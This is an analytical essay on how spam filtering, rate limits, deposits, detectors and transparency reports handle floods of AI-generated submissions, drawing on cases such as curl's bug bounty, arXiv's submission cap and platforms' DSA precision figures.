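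The card networks could also have recognised many of these payments. Merchants label each card transaction with a category code, and 85% of the pharmacy purchases carried the correct code for drug stores, probably because Visa fined banks for false codes.

Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned that closing these banks should not be expected to end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before. Levchenko and colleagues also had doubts about pressing the banks directly, because it might take longer than a seller needs to find a new bank, and selling the goods might be legal where the bank is. Some of the same researchers reported in 2012 that brand owners' complaints to the card networks had since led to the closure of merchant accounts and seriously harmed several sellers. This supports the original argument for targeting payments, but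 only for spam that sells something by card, since a fraudster who asks for gift cards or cryptocurrency doesn't need a merchant account.

Acting against payments has a great advantage over filtering because nobody has to judge messages. Wrongly closing a merchant account severely harms the shop that owns it, but there are far fewer merchant accounts than emails, so people have time to review each one carefully.

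### What AI-written spam changes

Columbia University researchers working with the security company Barracuda estimated that by April 2025 AI had written 51% of the spam they examined and 14% of the business email compromise messages, in which a fraudster poses as a manager or supplier to get a payment. They trained a detector on mail from before ChatGPT's release, which they could assume people had written. The AI-written messages were more formal and had fewer mistakes, but didn't sound noticeably more urgent.

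Those messages all came from mail that Barracuda's systems had already caught. The 51% shows that spammers use AI, but it can't be used to judge whether AI helps them get past filters. It also doesn't mean that spam doubled, since spammers may be using AI for messages they used to write by hand.

There is good reason to expect generated text to have a modest effect on bulk spam. In 2008, Storm's machines already composed a different message for every recipient by filling templates with words from lists, and each message cost almost nothing to write. A spammer with better prose still needs a trusted domain, a clean internet address and a bank account. But better prose does make it harder for people to protect themselves by distrusting bank letters full of spelling mistakes.

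Targeted phishing is more worrying, because the time needed to write each message used to limit how many an attacker could send. A person who spends half an hour researching each victim can send about 16 messages in a working day, while a language model can produce thousands. In a 2024 experiment led by the Harvard researcher Fred Heiding, 54% of recipients clicked a link in messages that an AI system had researched and written on its own. Messages from human experts did equally well, and generic phishing messages got 12%. The percentages are rough because the 101 participants were split into four groups, and the experiment tested people rather than filters.

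Filters have less evidence against a tailored message because it goes to one person, so there are no copies to compare and no earlier complaints. If it comes from a new domain, a reputation check may still catch it. But if it comes from a real supplier's hijacked account and asks only for a change of bank details, it passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC, contains no suspicious link, and resembles ordinary business mail. The best defence is then probably to phone the supplier before paying.

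### How far the comparison holds

Email filtering did well on the measures that matter for keeping pace. Google said in 2015 that spam made up less than 0.1% of the average Gmail inbox and that less than 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder. At those rates, someone who gets 45 wanted messages a day would find one spam message in their inbox about every three weeks and have one wanted message misfiled about every six weeks. Google reported these figures itself, and they probably miss some errors, because people who never open their spam folder can't report wanted mail that ends up there.

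The spam folder is also the main reason to be careful when comparing spam filtering with moderation. A misfiled message stays in the recipient's private mailbox, where they can recover it with one click. Recipients review the filter's decisions themselves, so there is no appeals queue. When a platform removes a post, readers can't reverse the decision and usually don't know about it. If a platform had Google's 0.05% false-positive rate, it would remove 500 of every million legitimate posts, and each author would need someone at the company to restore the post.

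Email providers reject some messages at the server, before they reach any folder, as Hotmail did with most of Storm's. When a legitimate message is rejected this way, the recipient gets no sign of it, though the sender usually gets an error notice. Providers reserve rejection mostly for senders with a bad record. Platforms could sensibly do the same, hiding or demoting a post when the evidence is about its content and refusing it outright only when there is strong evidence against the account.

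Spam is also unusually easy to define. Graham observed that anyone hired to throw out another person's spam would have little trouble doing it. By contrast, the annotators in the Twitter study agreed only moderately on which tweets were hateful. A platform can let users choose different filters for what they see, but it has to apply the same rules to everybody about what stays public.

Much of an email filter's confidence that a message is spam comes from how common spam is. The same evidence justifies far less confidence on a platform where violations are rare.

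| Share of items that violate the rules | After one word 50 times commoner in violations | After two such words |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the email example) | 98% | 99.96% |
| 1% | 34% | 96% |
| 0.29% (hateful tweets) | 13% | 88% |

A word that makes an email almost certain to be spam leaves a tweet with only a 13% chance of being hateful, and the 88% figure for two words still relies on the false assumption that they are independent. A flood of generated abuse would raise the starting rate of abuse and make detection more precise, as in the example of a million posts. That helps most with abuse that resembles spam, where one operator sends huge numbers of items for money.

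Nearly everything that worked against email spam, including reputation and pressure on payments, should also work against scams, fake listings and streaming fraud. These methods work much less well against a boy who makes one fake nude of a classmate, because he sends it from an ordinary account with a clean record and expects no income from it.

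## Limiting who can post, how often and at what cost

Some of the most effective defences against spam targeted the sender instead of the message. Any service that accepts submissions can similarly reduce the number it has to judge by limiting how many each person sends, or by requiring a fee or some effort for each one.

Such limits are attractive because producing an item is often far cheaper than reviewing it. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), by the founder of the data-transfer program curl, includes an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of one large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 possible security flaws. Reviewing them at half an hour each cost $128,000, so each finding cost about 9 cents to produce and $36 to check. Contrast sells security software, so it has an interest in striking examples, but even if each check took only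 three minutes, checking would cost about 40 times as much as producing.

### What a thousand accounts cost

Besides rate limits, a platform can use an account-age rule, which makes new accounts wait before they can post. It can also charge a fee for every item, or take a deposit and refund it if the item is acceptable. An identity check ties an account to something harder to get, such as a phone number or a passport. Proof of personhood is a stricter check that an applicant is a real person who hasn't enrolled before, perhaps using an iris scan, and each person receives only one credential.

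Platforms can also withhold income or recommendations, and AI companies can make their generators refuse some requests. The prices below are illustrative, except the price of the phone check.

| Defence | Abuser with 1,000 accounts | Honest newcomer | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two items a month per account | Can still send 2,000 a month | Pays nothing, unless prolific | Abuser opens more accounts |
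| 30-day wait for new accounts | Waits 30 days once, since all the accounts age together | Waits 30 days | Abuser buys or hijacks old accounts |
| Phone check | Pays about $260 | Pays nothing with a phone, can't join without one | Sellers rent out numbers |
| Proof of personhood | Pays $20,000 if 1,000 people each charge $20 | Hands over a scan or document | People rent out credentials |
| $5 deposit per item | Loses $5,000 per 1,000 rejected items | Puts down $5, usually gets it back | Reviewers reject good items, or the possible reward dwarfs $5 |
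| No income without an audience | Needs 1,000 audiences | Works unpaid at first | Abuser fakes the audience or earns money elsewhere |
| Safeguards in the generator | Pays nothing extra, since one generator can supply every account | Has some legitimate requests refused | Abuser uses a model without safeguards |

University of Cambridge researchers tracked the market for fake accounts for a year and published their results in *Science* in December 2025. They found that verifying an account by text message cost an average of about 26 cents in the United States and 10 cents in Britain, but nearly $5 in Japan.

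The cheaper it is to get another account, the less a rate limit restrains an abuser. If a platform halves its limit to one item a month, an abuser with 1,000 accounts can keep posting the same amount by buying 1,000 more for $260. If each account requires a different person's credential, those extra accounts cost $20,000. This requirement, known as proof of personhood, also makes bans much more effective, because a banned person can't enrol again. But it excludes people who have no identity documents or refuse a biometric scan, and it doesn't show who wrote a post. Someone with a genuine credential can let a language model post all day, so the platform still needs the rate limit.

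### A five-dollar deposit

Suppose a software project requires a $5 deposit with every security report and keeps it only if it rejects the report. Someone who sends 1,000 worthless reports loses $5,000 if reviewers reject them all. An honest sender whose reports are wrongly rejected 2% of the time loses an average of 10 cents per report. A non-refundable $5 fee would cost both senders the full $5 per report.

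The 10-cent figure depends on what the project counts as a rejection. Even in good years, only about 15% of the reports curl received described real vulnerabilities. Many of the others came from people who had made an honest mistake or found an ordinary bug. If curl kept the deposit for every report it couldn't confirm, the average reporter would lose about $4.25 per report. To be fair to honest reporters, the project would have to keep deposits only for careless or invented reports, so reviewers would have to judge the sender's effort as well as the claim.

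Whether a deposit deters bad reports also depends on the size of the possible reward. Over almost seven years, curl's bug bounty paid people who reported security flaws more than $100,000 for 87 vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each. With a $5 deposit, a sender would break even if about one report in 230 succeeded. The deposit would therefore deter someone who knew their reports were worthless, but not someone who thought a chatbot might have found something.

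Stenberg considered charging for reports but chose to end the bounty instead. In *The pressure* and the posts before it, he explains that international payments and refund disputes would create more work, and that a charge would keep out some people with real findings. His choice makes sense because removing a possible $1,150 reward changes the incentive to submit a report far more than adding a possible $5 loss.

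### curl stops paying

Human reviewers of curl's security reports coped well until 2025. That year, the share of reports they could confirm fell from over 15% to below 5%, largely because people submitted AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist.

Stenberg first tried less drastic remedies, according to the Linux news site LWN. He added a question about AI use to the submission form, and people answered it honestly for three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026 he closed the bounty and moved reporting from HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, to the code-hosting site GitHub.

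Reports fell sharply at first. In March curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards, because GitHub's reporting tools were inadequate. Reports then arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, but Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) puts the confirmed share back at 15–16%. That is at least three times the 2025 share, so curl had at least six times as many real vulnerabilities to fix.

Ending the bounty may have driven away people who were only after money, but language models also became much better at finding real flaws around the same time. Developers from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend. Money also can't fully explain the original problem, because other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Node, had seen no meaningful rise in reports.

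During one bad stretch in October 2026, curl was receiving about 10 new reports a day, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of October 24. Worthless reports had almost stopped, but the maintainers were more overloaded than ever. On October 26 they began handling low- and medium-severity reports in public so outsiders could help. Stenberg accepts in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users have the fix. Over 90% of recent submissions were below high severity, so the change covers most of the work. By mid-November people had filed more than 50 reports under the new process, and curl had 18 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, according to Stenberg's email of November 14.

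A deposit or an identity check would do little for curl now, because most people sending reports would pass the check and deserve their money back.

### arXiv limits everyone

arXiv is a website where researchers post papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators check that each submission meets basic scholarly standards. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and the latter led to almost 9,000 support requests, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*.

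arXiv tightened its rules in stages. In late 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting most review articles and opinion papers that hadn't already passed peer review, which let it use other people's reviewers as a filter. The Decoder notes that ordinary research papers were unaffected. In January 2026 arXiv stopped treating a university email address as sufficient for a first submission. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that newcomers now need an endorsement from an established author in their field, a change meant to reduce fraudulent submissions. Such an endorsement is easy to get for a student whose supervisor posts there regularly, and much harder for someone who knows no one in the field.

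A one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output came in May. It should work better than curl's bans, because researchers want credit under their own names and can't easily return under new ones. But enforcing it is difficult. One study found nearly 150,000 invented references in papers posted to four preprint sites in 2025. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* quotes the research-integrity specialist Reese Richardson, who doubts that penalties can work at that scale.

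Since October 1, 2026, each person can submit at most two papers a month to arXiv and have at most three under consideration at once. According to a summary of the terms by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), rejected papers count towards the limit, but papers submitted by a co-author don't. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors took up a disproportionate share of moderators' time, and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result.

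arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in its first month under the cap, 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is too short to judge the cap, and arXiv might have received even more without it. But at two papers each, at least 21,000 different people must have submitted, so a few prolific authors can't account for most of the volume. Some groups may also be taking turns submitting, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) predicted when arXiv announced the limit.

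The biologist Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science people can share each month now depends on how much time moderators have. Researchers who use AI to get from one question to the next in days may have more than two good papers a month, and the cap restricts them as much as people who post filler. This is a real drawback, but somebody has to wait when moderators can't read everything. The cap mostly delays prolific authors, while a newcomer with one paper loses nothing and may get a faster decision. arXiv calls the cap a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools.

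### A magazine closes and a bookshop doesn't

Clarkesworld, an American science-fiction magazine, pays by the word and accepts stories from unknown writers. By February 20, 2023, it had received about 700 stories that month written by people and 500 generated by AI, and its editor, Neil Clarke, closed submissions. He blamed websites and videos that promoted AI-written stories as an easy way to make money. The AI-generated stories were bad and easy to reject, but someone still had to open them.

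Closing submissions is the strictest rate limit. It had little effect on people using generators, who could send the same stories elsewhere, but new writers lost one of the genre's better-paying markets. Clarke rejected submission fees because many good writers can't afford them. He reopened in March with software that looks for suspicious patterns, much like a spam filter, and moves likely machine-written stories down the queue. A wrongly flagged writer waits longer, but the story still gets read. In 2025 the magazine was still open to unknown writers and still barred AI-written stories.

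Amazon set a much looser limit in September 2023, when it capped self-publishing accounts at three new titles a day and said that very few publishers would notice. It had also begun requiring authors to disclose AI-generated text or images to the company, but not to readers. The cap allows each account more than 1,000 books a year, far more than any human author could write. At that pace, about 3,300 accounts could have produced the roughly 300,000 new e-books a month that *The Economist* reported for late 2025. That was about three times the monthly figure before ChatGPT, so the cap didn't hold down the total. It may still have stopped individual accounts from uploading hundreds of books at a time.

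### Taking away the income, or the generator

Withholding payment, as Deezer does for fraudulent streams, makes filler less profitable. YouTube shares advertising revenue only with channels that have at least 1,000 subscribers and either 4,000 hours of viewing in a year or a very large audience for short videos. Someone with 1,000 channels would need a million subscriptions to earn from all of them. Honest newcomers also go unpaid until they reach the threshold, which hurts people trying to make a living more than it hurts hobbyists.

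Withholding income has no effect on scammers, who get their money from victims, or on people who post abuse out of spite. Reducing reach works better against scammers because they need people to see their posts. But a platform that reduces a legitimate user's reach by mistake largely silences that user, who may never find out.

An AI company can act earlier, by training its model to refuse certain requests and by suspending customers who keep making them. This works best when the item is harmful in itself, like the sexualised images that people requested from Grok. The model may also refuse legitimate requests from novelists and researchers. This approach fails when an abuser can download a model and run it privately, because nobody else sees the requests and further training can often remove the safeguards.

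Refusals also do little to stop most of the material in the cases above, because a short story or a security report is a reasonable thing to ask a model for. The problem arises when people send hundreds of them to an editor or maintainer who has to read them, and the model's owner usually can't see that happening.

### Watermarks, signed records and detectors

If generated material is overwhelming reviewers, platforms can try to filter posts by origin. One method is to check for a watermark, a hidden pattern that the generator adds to its output. Google DeepMind's SynthID, for example, uses a secret key to bias the model's choice between words that would fit about equally well. Software with the key can detect the bias later, although the signal is weaker if the text is short or somebody rewrites it.

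Some cameras and image generators attach a signed provenance record, such as Content Credentials, that describes how a file was made and edited. The signature makes a forged record detectable, but anyone can delete the record, and a screenshot doesn't carry it over. Viewers also see it only if platforms read and display it. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video carrying Content Credentials to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any indication that it wasn't real.

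These provenance marks rarely lead to false accusations, because ordinary writing and photographs are very unlikely to contain one by chance. However, checking for them misses a great deal of generated content, and people with something to hide are the most likely to remove a mark or choose a generator that doesn't add one.

Detectors of AI-written text estimate from the wording alone whether a machine wrote something, so they can wrongly flag the work of people who have never used a generator. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English-exam essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, but hardly any essays by American schoolchildren. Many of the detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of a machine, and people writing in a second language tend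 to use common words in common patterns.

The best detectors have improved a lot since then. Jabarian and Imas compared three commercial products and one open-source model in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). One product, Pangram, had error rates close to zero, even on short passages and on text that another tool had reworded to sound human. It was the only one that could keep false positives to 0.5% without losing accuracy. That would be a good result for a magazine but could still mean many false accusations on a large platform. If people had written all 990,000 legitimate posts in the earlier example, a detector with a 0.5% false positive rate would wrongly label 4,950 of them as AI-generated.

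A wrong label can do lasting harm in a school or workplace, where it amounts to an accusation of cheating. Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector in August 2023 after calculating that, even at the 1% false positive rate Turnitin claimed, the software would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers its students submitted in 2022. A student can show drafts or an editing history, if any exist, but a detector's score gives them nothing specific to rebut, whereas anyone can compare two files that software flags as copies.

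### Good reports that machines wrote

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would often fail to separate useful submissions from useless ones. In *ignore the slop* (October 2026), Stenberg wrote that curl had received hundreds of vulnerability reports in recent months, all involving AI to some extent, and that they were typically accurate. A filter that rejected any report made with AI would have rejected all of them, including those describing real vulnerabilities. Attackers with the same tools could then have found flaws that curl's maintainers didn't know about.

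The same problem arises on a social platform. Suppose that 300,000 of the million posts in the earlier example involved AI, perhaps for translation or editing, and that these include 8,000 of the 10,000 violating posts. A platform that removed everything AI-assisted would catch 80% of the violations but also remove 292,000 legitimate posts, for a precision of under 3%. AI involvement would therefore be a poor reason to remove a post, but knowing about it could still help with triage, since an AI-assisted post would be about nine times as likely as any other to break the rules.

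Whether a person or a machine wrote a submission matters more when the rule is about authorship itself, as at Clarkesworld, which requires stories to be written by people regardless of quality. arXiv, by contrast, allows authors to use AI if they disclose it, and suspends them only for what its scientific director calls "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", according to CERN Courier (2026). Examples include references to papers that don't exist and a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers. Anyone, including the accused author, can check such evidence, and it shows that the author didn't read the paper before submitting it.

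curl has also moved towards rules that apply however someone works. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* asks people to explain a problem briefly in their own words instead of pasting in a long AI-generated explanation. In October 2026, after a rise in AI-assisted code changes of uneven quality, the project limited every contributor to two open proposals at a time, whether or not they use AI.

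## What platforms report about wrongful removals

curl's maintainers know what share of their security reports are real because they check every one. A platform that removes hundreds of millions of posts can't do that, so it has to estimate how often it is wrong. For years, most platforms published only counts, such as removals, appeals and reversals. Meta began publishing its precision, the share of removals that were correct, in December 2025. In February 2026 the largest platforms in the EU published their first reports on a common template, which includes precision and recall. The new figures are much more useful than counts, but several of them seem to measure something other than what their names suggest, and one set can't all be true of the same posts.

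### One removal in ten, one post in thousands

Meta's earlier statements about mistakes didn't include enough information to calculate an error rate. In its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta said it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75% since January. A 75% cut could mean a fall from 40% to 10% or from 4% to 1%.

Precision is easier to interpret. Meta estimates it by having people relabel a sample of its removals, and put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram for the third quarter of 2025. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, reports that the company counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram that quarter. That makes about 52.7 million wrongful removals in three months, or 573,000 a day.

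If those mistakes were 10% of Facebook's removals and 13% of Instagram's, Meta removed about 490 million items in total. People posted "hundreds of billions" of items in the same quarter. If that means at least 200 billion, Meta wrongly removed at most about one in 3,800 items, which is consistent with its claim that the rate was less than one in 1,000.

About one in nine of the posts Meta removes is taken down by mistake. But if those mistakes fell evenly on all users, someone who publishes ten items a day would lose at most about one legitimate item a year.

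Meta reported that its rate of mistakes stayed about the same in the fourth quarter, apart from a bug that briefly more than doubled the number of false positives. It didn't say how long the bug lasted. If daily false positives had doubled for three days, the bug would have removed about 1.7 million more legitimate items but lowered precision for the whole quarter only from 90% to 89.7%, so a fault that lasts a few days is hard to detect from a quarterly average.

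By the end of June 2026, Meta put precision, the share of removals that were correct, at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. The share of Instagram removals that were wrong had therefore fallen from almost 13% to about 8%.

### What a global average can hide

Facebook's change from just over 90% to 91% may only be sampling error. Meta says it expresses the uncertainty in its estimates as a range, but the headline figures don't include one. With a sample of 1,000 removals, an estimate of 90% could easily be two points too high or too low.

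Labelling mistakes can distort the figure much more. Suppose 95% of removals are correct, and each labeller misjudges 5% of both violating and non-violating posts. The labellers would confirm only 90.5% of the removals, so wrongful removals would seem almost twice as common as they are. Using a third labeller to break ties, as Meta sometimes does, corrects most independent mistakes. Mistakes that all the labellers share instead make precision look too high.

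The average also combines easy and difficult decisions. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), spam made up 10.9 million of the 23.8 million unpaid items that Facebook removed in the EU in the first half of 2025. If precision were 97% for spam and 84% for everything else, the average would still be 90%, so it is a poor guide to how often Facebook is wrong when it removes a post as bullying.

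Precision can also rise because a platform removes fewer posts. *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), a Danish government study by Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, cites research by Digitalt Ansvar, which found that Meta's moderation of Instagram in the EU shrank by 74% during 2025, after the company changed its policies that January. If Meta mostly stopped making its least certain removals, precision would have improved even if its classifiers were no better at telling violating posts from legitimate ones. Legitimate users would still be better off, but more violating posts would stay up, which precision doesn't measure.

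### Eight platforms, one template

The DSA also requires platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation is, but until recently the reports varied widely in format. European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) explains that platforms must now use a machine-readable template, with the same categories as the EU's public database of moderation decisions. Trujillo and colleagues compiled what eight social networks reported about their automated systems for the second half of 2025:

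| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 |
| YouTube, user content | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 |

X reports the highest precision for its software, with two mistakes per 1,000 actions, and YouTube the lowest, with about 136 per 1,000 on user content. These figures are weak evidence of which software is more reliable, because the platforms assess themselves and apparently calculate the rates in different ways.

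Even Meta's two precision figures are hard to reconcile. The EU report gives 96% for Facebook's automated systems, which made 81% of Facebook's removals in the EU in the first half of 2025. The global figure for all removals was a little above 90%. If both EU figures held worldwide, human reviewers would have to be wrong in about a third of their removals to bring the average down that far. More likely, the two precision figures cover different regions and kinds of decision, or Meta measures them differently.

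### How to miss half the violations with an accuracy of 1.00

Facebook's figures for accuracy and recall can both be right because most posts are harmless. If its software checks a million posts and 1,000 violate the rules, a recall of 0.52 means it catches 520 and misses 480. A precision of 0.96 means it also acts on about 22 legitimate posts. Those 502 mistakes give an accuracy of 99.95%, which rounds to 1.00. With the same precision and recall, accuracy would round to 1.00 whenever fewer than about 1% of posts break the rules.

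An accuracy well below 1.00 is therefore the stranger result. If a platform left out all the posts that its software correctly ignored, accuracy would be at its lowest possible value:

minimum accuracy = correct removals ÷ (correct removals + wrongful removals + misses).

TikTok's reported precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least about 0.917, and it reported 0.918, so it seems to have left out nearly all the ordinary posts. Snapchat's precision and recall imply an accuracy of at least 0.896, but the company reported 0.84. No single set of posts can produce all three figures, so at least one must be wrong or come from a different sample. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) replaced the original five weeks after the original came out, so anyone who quotes Snapchat's figures should also give the version.

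TikTok's recall is also suspicious because it matches the company's automation rate. TikTok reported a recall of 0.938 and said that software handled 93.8% of the violating content the company acted on. It probably divided automated removals by all removals, which is a useful measure of automation but ignores every violating video that neither software nor a person found. A platform that found hardly any abuse could still report a recall of 94% this way.

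YouTube's recall of 0.0015 is even harder to believe. Combined with its accuracy and precision, it would mean that about 1.1% of items broke the rules and that software caught roughly one in 670 of them. But YouTube also reported taking about 30 million actions against user content on its own initiative. If software took even half of those, that recall would imply more than eight billion violating items in six months, or about 18 for each of YouTube's 479 million monthly users in the EU.

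The figure may cover only one of YouTube's automated systems and count everything the others caught as a miss. The spreadsheet may also contain a mistake. YouTube reported a recall of 0.9996 for advertisements, and a gap that large within one company is more likely to come from different definitions than from different abilities.

Platforms also had to report these rates for each of the EU's 24 official languages. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven and Pinterest none. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, so readers can't tell from a figure for Belgium, for example, whether the software makes more mistakes in Dutch than in French. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of its content.

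### Two records of the same decisions

Platforms report their restrictions twice, as individual entries in the public database and as totals in their half-yearly reports. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two for restrictions that platforms imposed on their own initiative, under their own rules:

| | Entries in the database | Total in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
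| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |

For Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest, the number of actions against user content in the platform's report is within 10% of the number in the database. YouTube's report lists more than 170 times as many actions as the database does. X scored worst of the eight platforms for its database entries but joint best for its report, so the researchers suspect that separate teams produce the two.

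For actions that followed a notice of illegal content, Snapchat's mismatch is reversed, with 1.76 million in the database and fewer than 3,000 in its report. According to the Danish study, this is probably because Snapchat adopted a new counting method for its report but kept the old one for the database. Snapchat used to report about 760,000 such notices a month, but now counts only those that people send through a special form, about 1,000.

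The database is also a poor source on AI-generated content. Nearly all of X's roughly 218,000 entries are labelled as synthetic media and only a few dozen as text, though people there mostly post text. TikTok never used the synthetic media label. Taken literally, the labels would mean that almost everything X restricts is synthetic and that TikTok has no problem with synthetic media.

Outsiders often can't tell which rule a platform enforced. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati found that platforms filed about 240 million decisions under "other" in their reports, including 91% of Snapchat's decisions and 70% of Facebook's. Without a count of decisions for each rule, outsiders can't check whether mistakes are more common for nudity than for spam.

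### TikTok's 2.5 million

With those cautions, TikTok's figures allow a rough count of its wrongful automated removals. Social Media Today (2026) quotes the company's own report for the second half of 2025, which puts removals in the EU at about 112 million. Software handled 93.8% of them without human review, and TikTok says 97.6% of the automated decisions were correct. That matches the precision in the harmonised data. The calculation is

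112 million × 0.938 × 0.024 ≈ 2.5 million wrongful removals.

This comes to about 13,700 a day, or one for every 70 monthly EU users over the six months. Social Media Today reported that TikTok removed about 104 million items in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically. At the same precision, about 2.3 million of those removals would have been wrong.

The 2.5 million include livestreams, advertisements, product listings and, for the first time, comments, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Losing a comment usually matters less than losing a video that took a day to make.

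More than half of TikTok's 258.7 million actions limited a post's visibility rather than removing it. If 2.4% of all actions were wrong, TikTok would have made about 6.2 million mistakes. Yet users filed about 2.5 million complaints a month in the same period, according to the Danish study, and TikTok fully or partly reversed its decision in 46% of them. Over six months, that is about 6.9 million reversals, more than the estimated number of mistakes, even though many wronged users never complain.

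TikTok's worldwide figures have a similar gap. In the last quarter of 2025 it removed 175.3 million videos, 152.6 million of them automatically, and reinstated 8.4 million, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. An error rate of 2.4% would account for only 3.7 million wrongful automated removals. If the other 4.7 million reinstatements also corrected mistakes, human reviewers must have made those mistakes, which would mean about a fifth of their removals were wrong.

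Some reversals probably aren't corrections of mistakes, since a company may give a user the benefit of the doubt or may have changed its rules since the removal. But the 97.6% could also be too high. TikTok describes those decisions as "confirmed as correct", and people can't have checked all 105 million. The figure could come from a random sample, as Meta's does, or TikTok could have counted every decision that nobody overturned as correct, including wrongful removals that users never appealed. Until the company explains its method, 2.5 million is best read as a low estimate.

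### Why appeals can't replace a sample

Platforms already count appeals, which makes them convenient but limited evidence of wrongful removals. Davy calls such counts operational metrics, as distinct from evaluation metrics such as precision, which require somebody to judge the posts. Successful appeals more than doubled when Meta's actions against nudity surged in late 2024, but that increase alone doesn't show whether precision fell.

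Suppose that precision had been 90% before the increase and that one wronged user in ten won an appeal. Very different changes could then have doubled the number of successful appeals:

| | Actions | Precision | Wrongful actions | Wronged users who win an appeal | Successful appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 33.3 million | 90% | 3.3 million | 10% | 333,000 |
| After, if precision held | 66.6 million | 90% | 6.7 million | 10% | 666,000 |
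| After, if precision fell | 66.6 million | 80% | 13.3 million | 5% | 666,000 |
| After, if precision rose | 66.6 million | 95% | 3.3 million | 20% | 666,000 |

The last two rows differ fourfold in wrongful actions but have the same number of successful appeals. Davy is probably right that at least some of the additional actions were against legitimate posts, because the last row requires wronged users to have become twice as likely to win an appeal, even though the total number of appeals stayed level. But the appeals can't show whether Meta's software became worse or made more decisions of the same quality.

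Willingness to appeal also varies with the type of removal. In the EU in the first half of 2025, complaints came to 21% of Facebook's removals for hateful conduct, and 12% of the complaints succeeded. For removals under its cybersecurity rules, complaints came to only 2.6% of removals, but 94% succeeded. In both categories, Meta restored about 2.5% of what it had removed. The share of cybersecurity removals that were wrong could be about 94% if the people who complained were typical, or about 2.5% if everyone else accepted a correct decision.

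A platform may have a low reversal rate simply because it doesn't answer complaints. LinkedIn reversed its decision in 69% of complaints and X in 6%, but three quarters of the complaints to X never reached a decision. *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (European Commission, 2026) reports almost 50 million reversals over two years, a total that leaves out mistakes nobody corrected.

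Before the common template, Meta measured accuracy in its EU reports by an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later undid, whether or not anybody had complained. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together in the first half of 2025. For ordinary Facebook posts, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. Meta warns that some restored posts hadn't been removed in error and that some wrongly removed posts are never restored.

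A high overturn rate could mean that the software makes more mistakes in a language, or that Meta corrects more of them. The rates were 18.5% for German and 23.1% for Italian, which have relatively many reviewers per user, and 6.0% for Romanian and 8.0% for Lithuanian, which have fewer. Mistakes in the smaller languages going uncorrected more often could explain this difference, but not why Maltese, with a single reviewer, had the highest rate of all.

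As early as 2019, independent experts commissioned by Facebook recommended that it publish precision and recall, and warned against relying on reversals as the only public measure of accuracy. Facebook replied that ambiguous posts would complicate such figures, although it already used them internally. Davy thinks EU lawmakers then repeated the problem. In a 2020 consultation, they asked companies which figures they already published, and the final list of required figures looks very similar. Because that list is in the law itself, it is slow to change.

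### What an auditor would need

Readers can't tell from the public database whether a removal was right, because it doesn't contain the posts. An entry gives details such as the date and the stated reason, but nothing that links it to a particular post. An auditor would need a random sample of the removed posts, chosen by someone other than the platform.

An auditor can estimate a precision of 90% to within one percentage point from about 3,500 removed posts, which a reviewer who decides 700 items a day could read in five days. Separate estimates for each of the 24 languages would take about 83,000 posts with the same margin, or 9,200 if the auditor accepted a margin of three points. A company that removes hundreds of millions of items a quarter could manage samples of these sizes.

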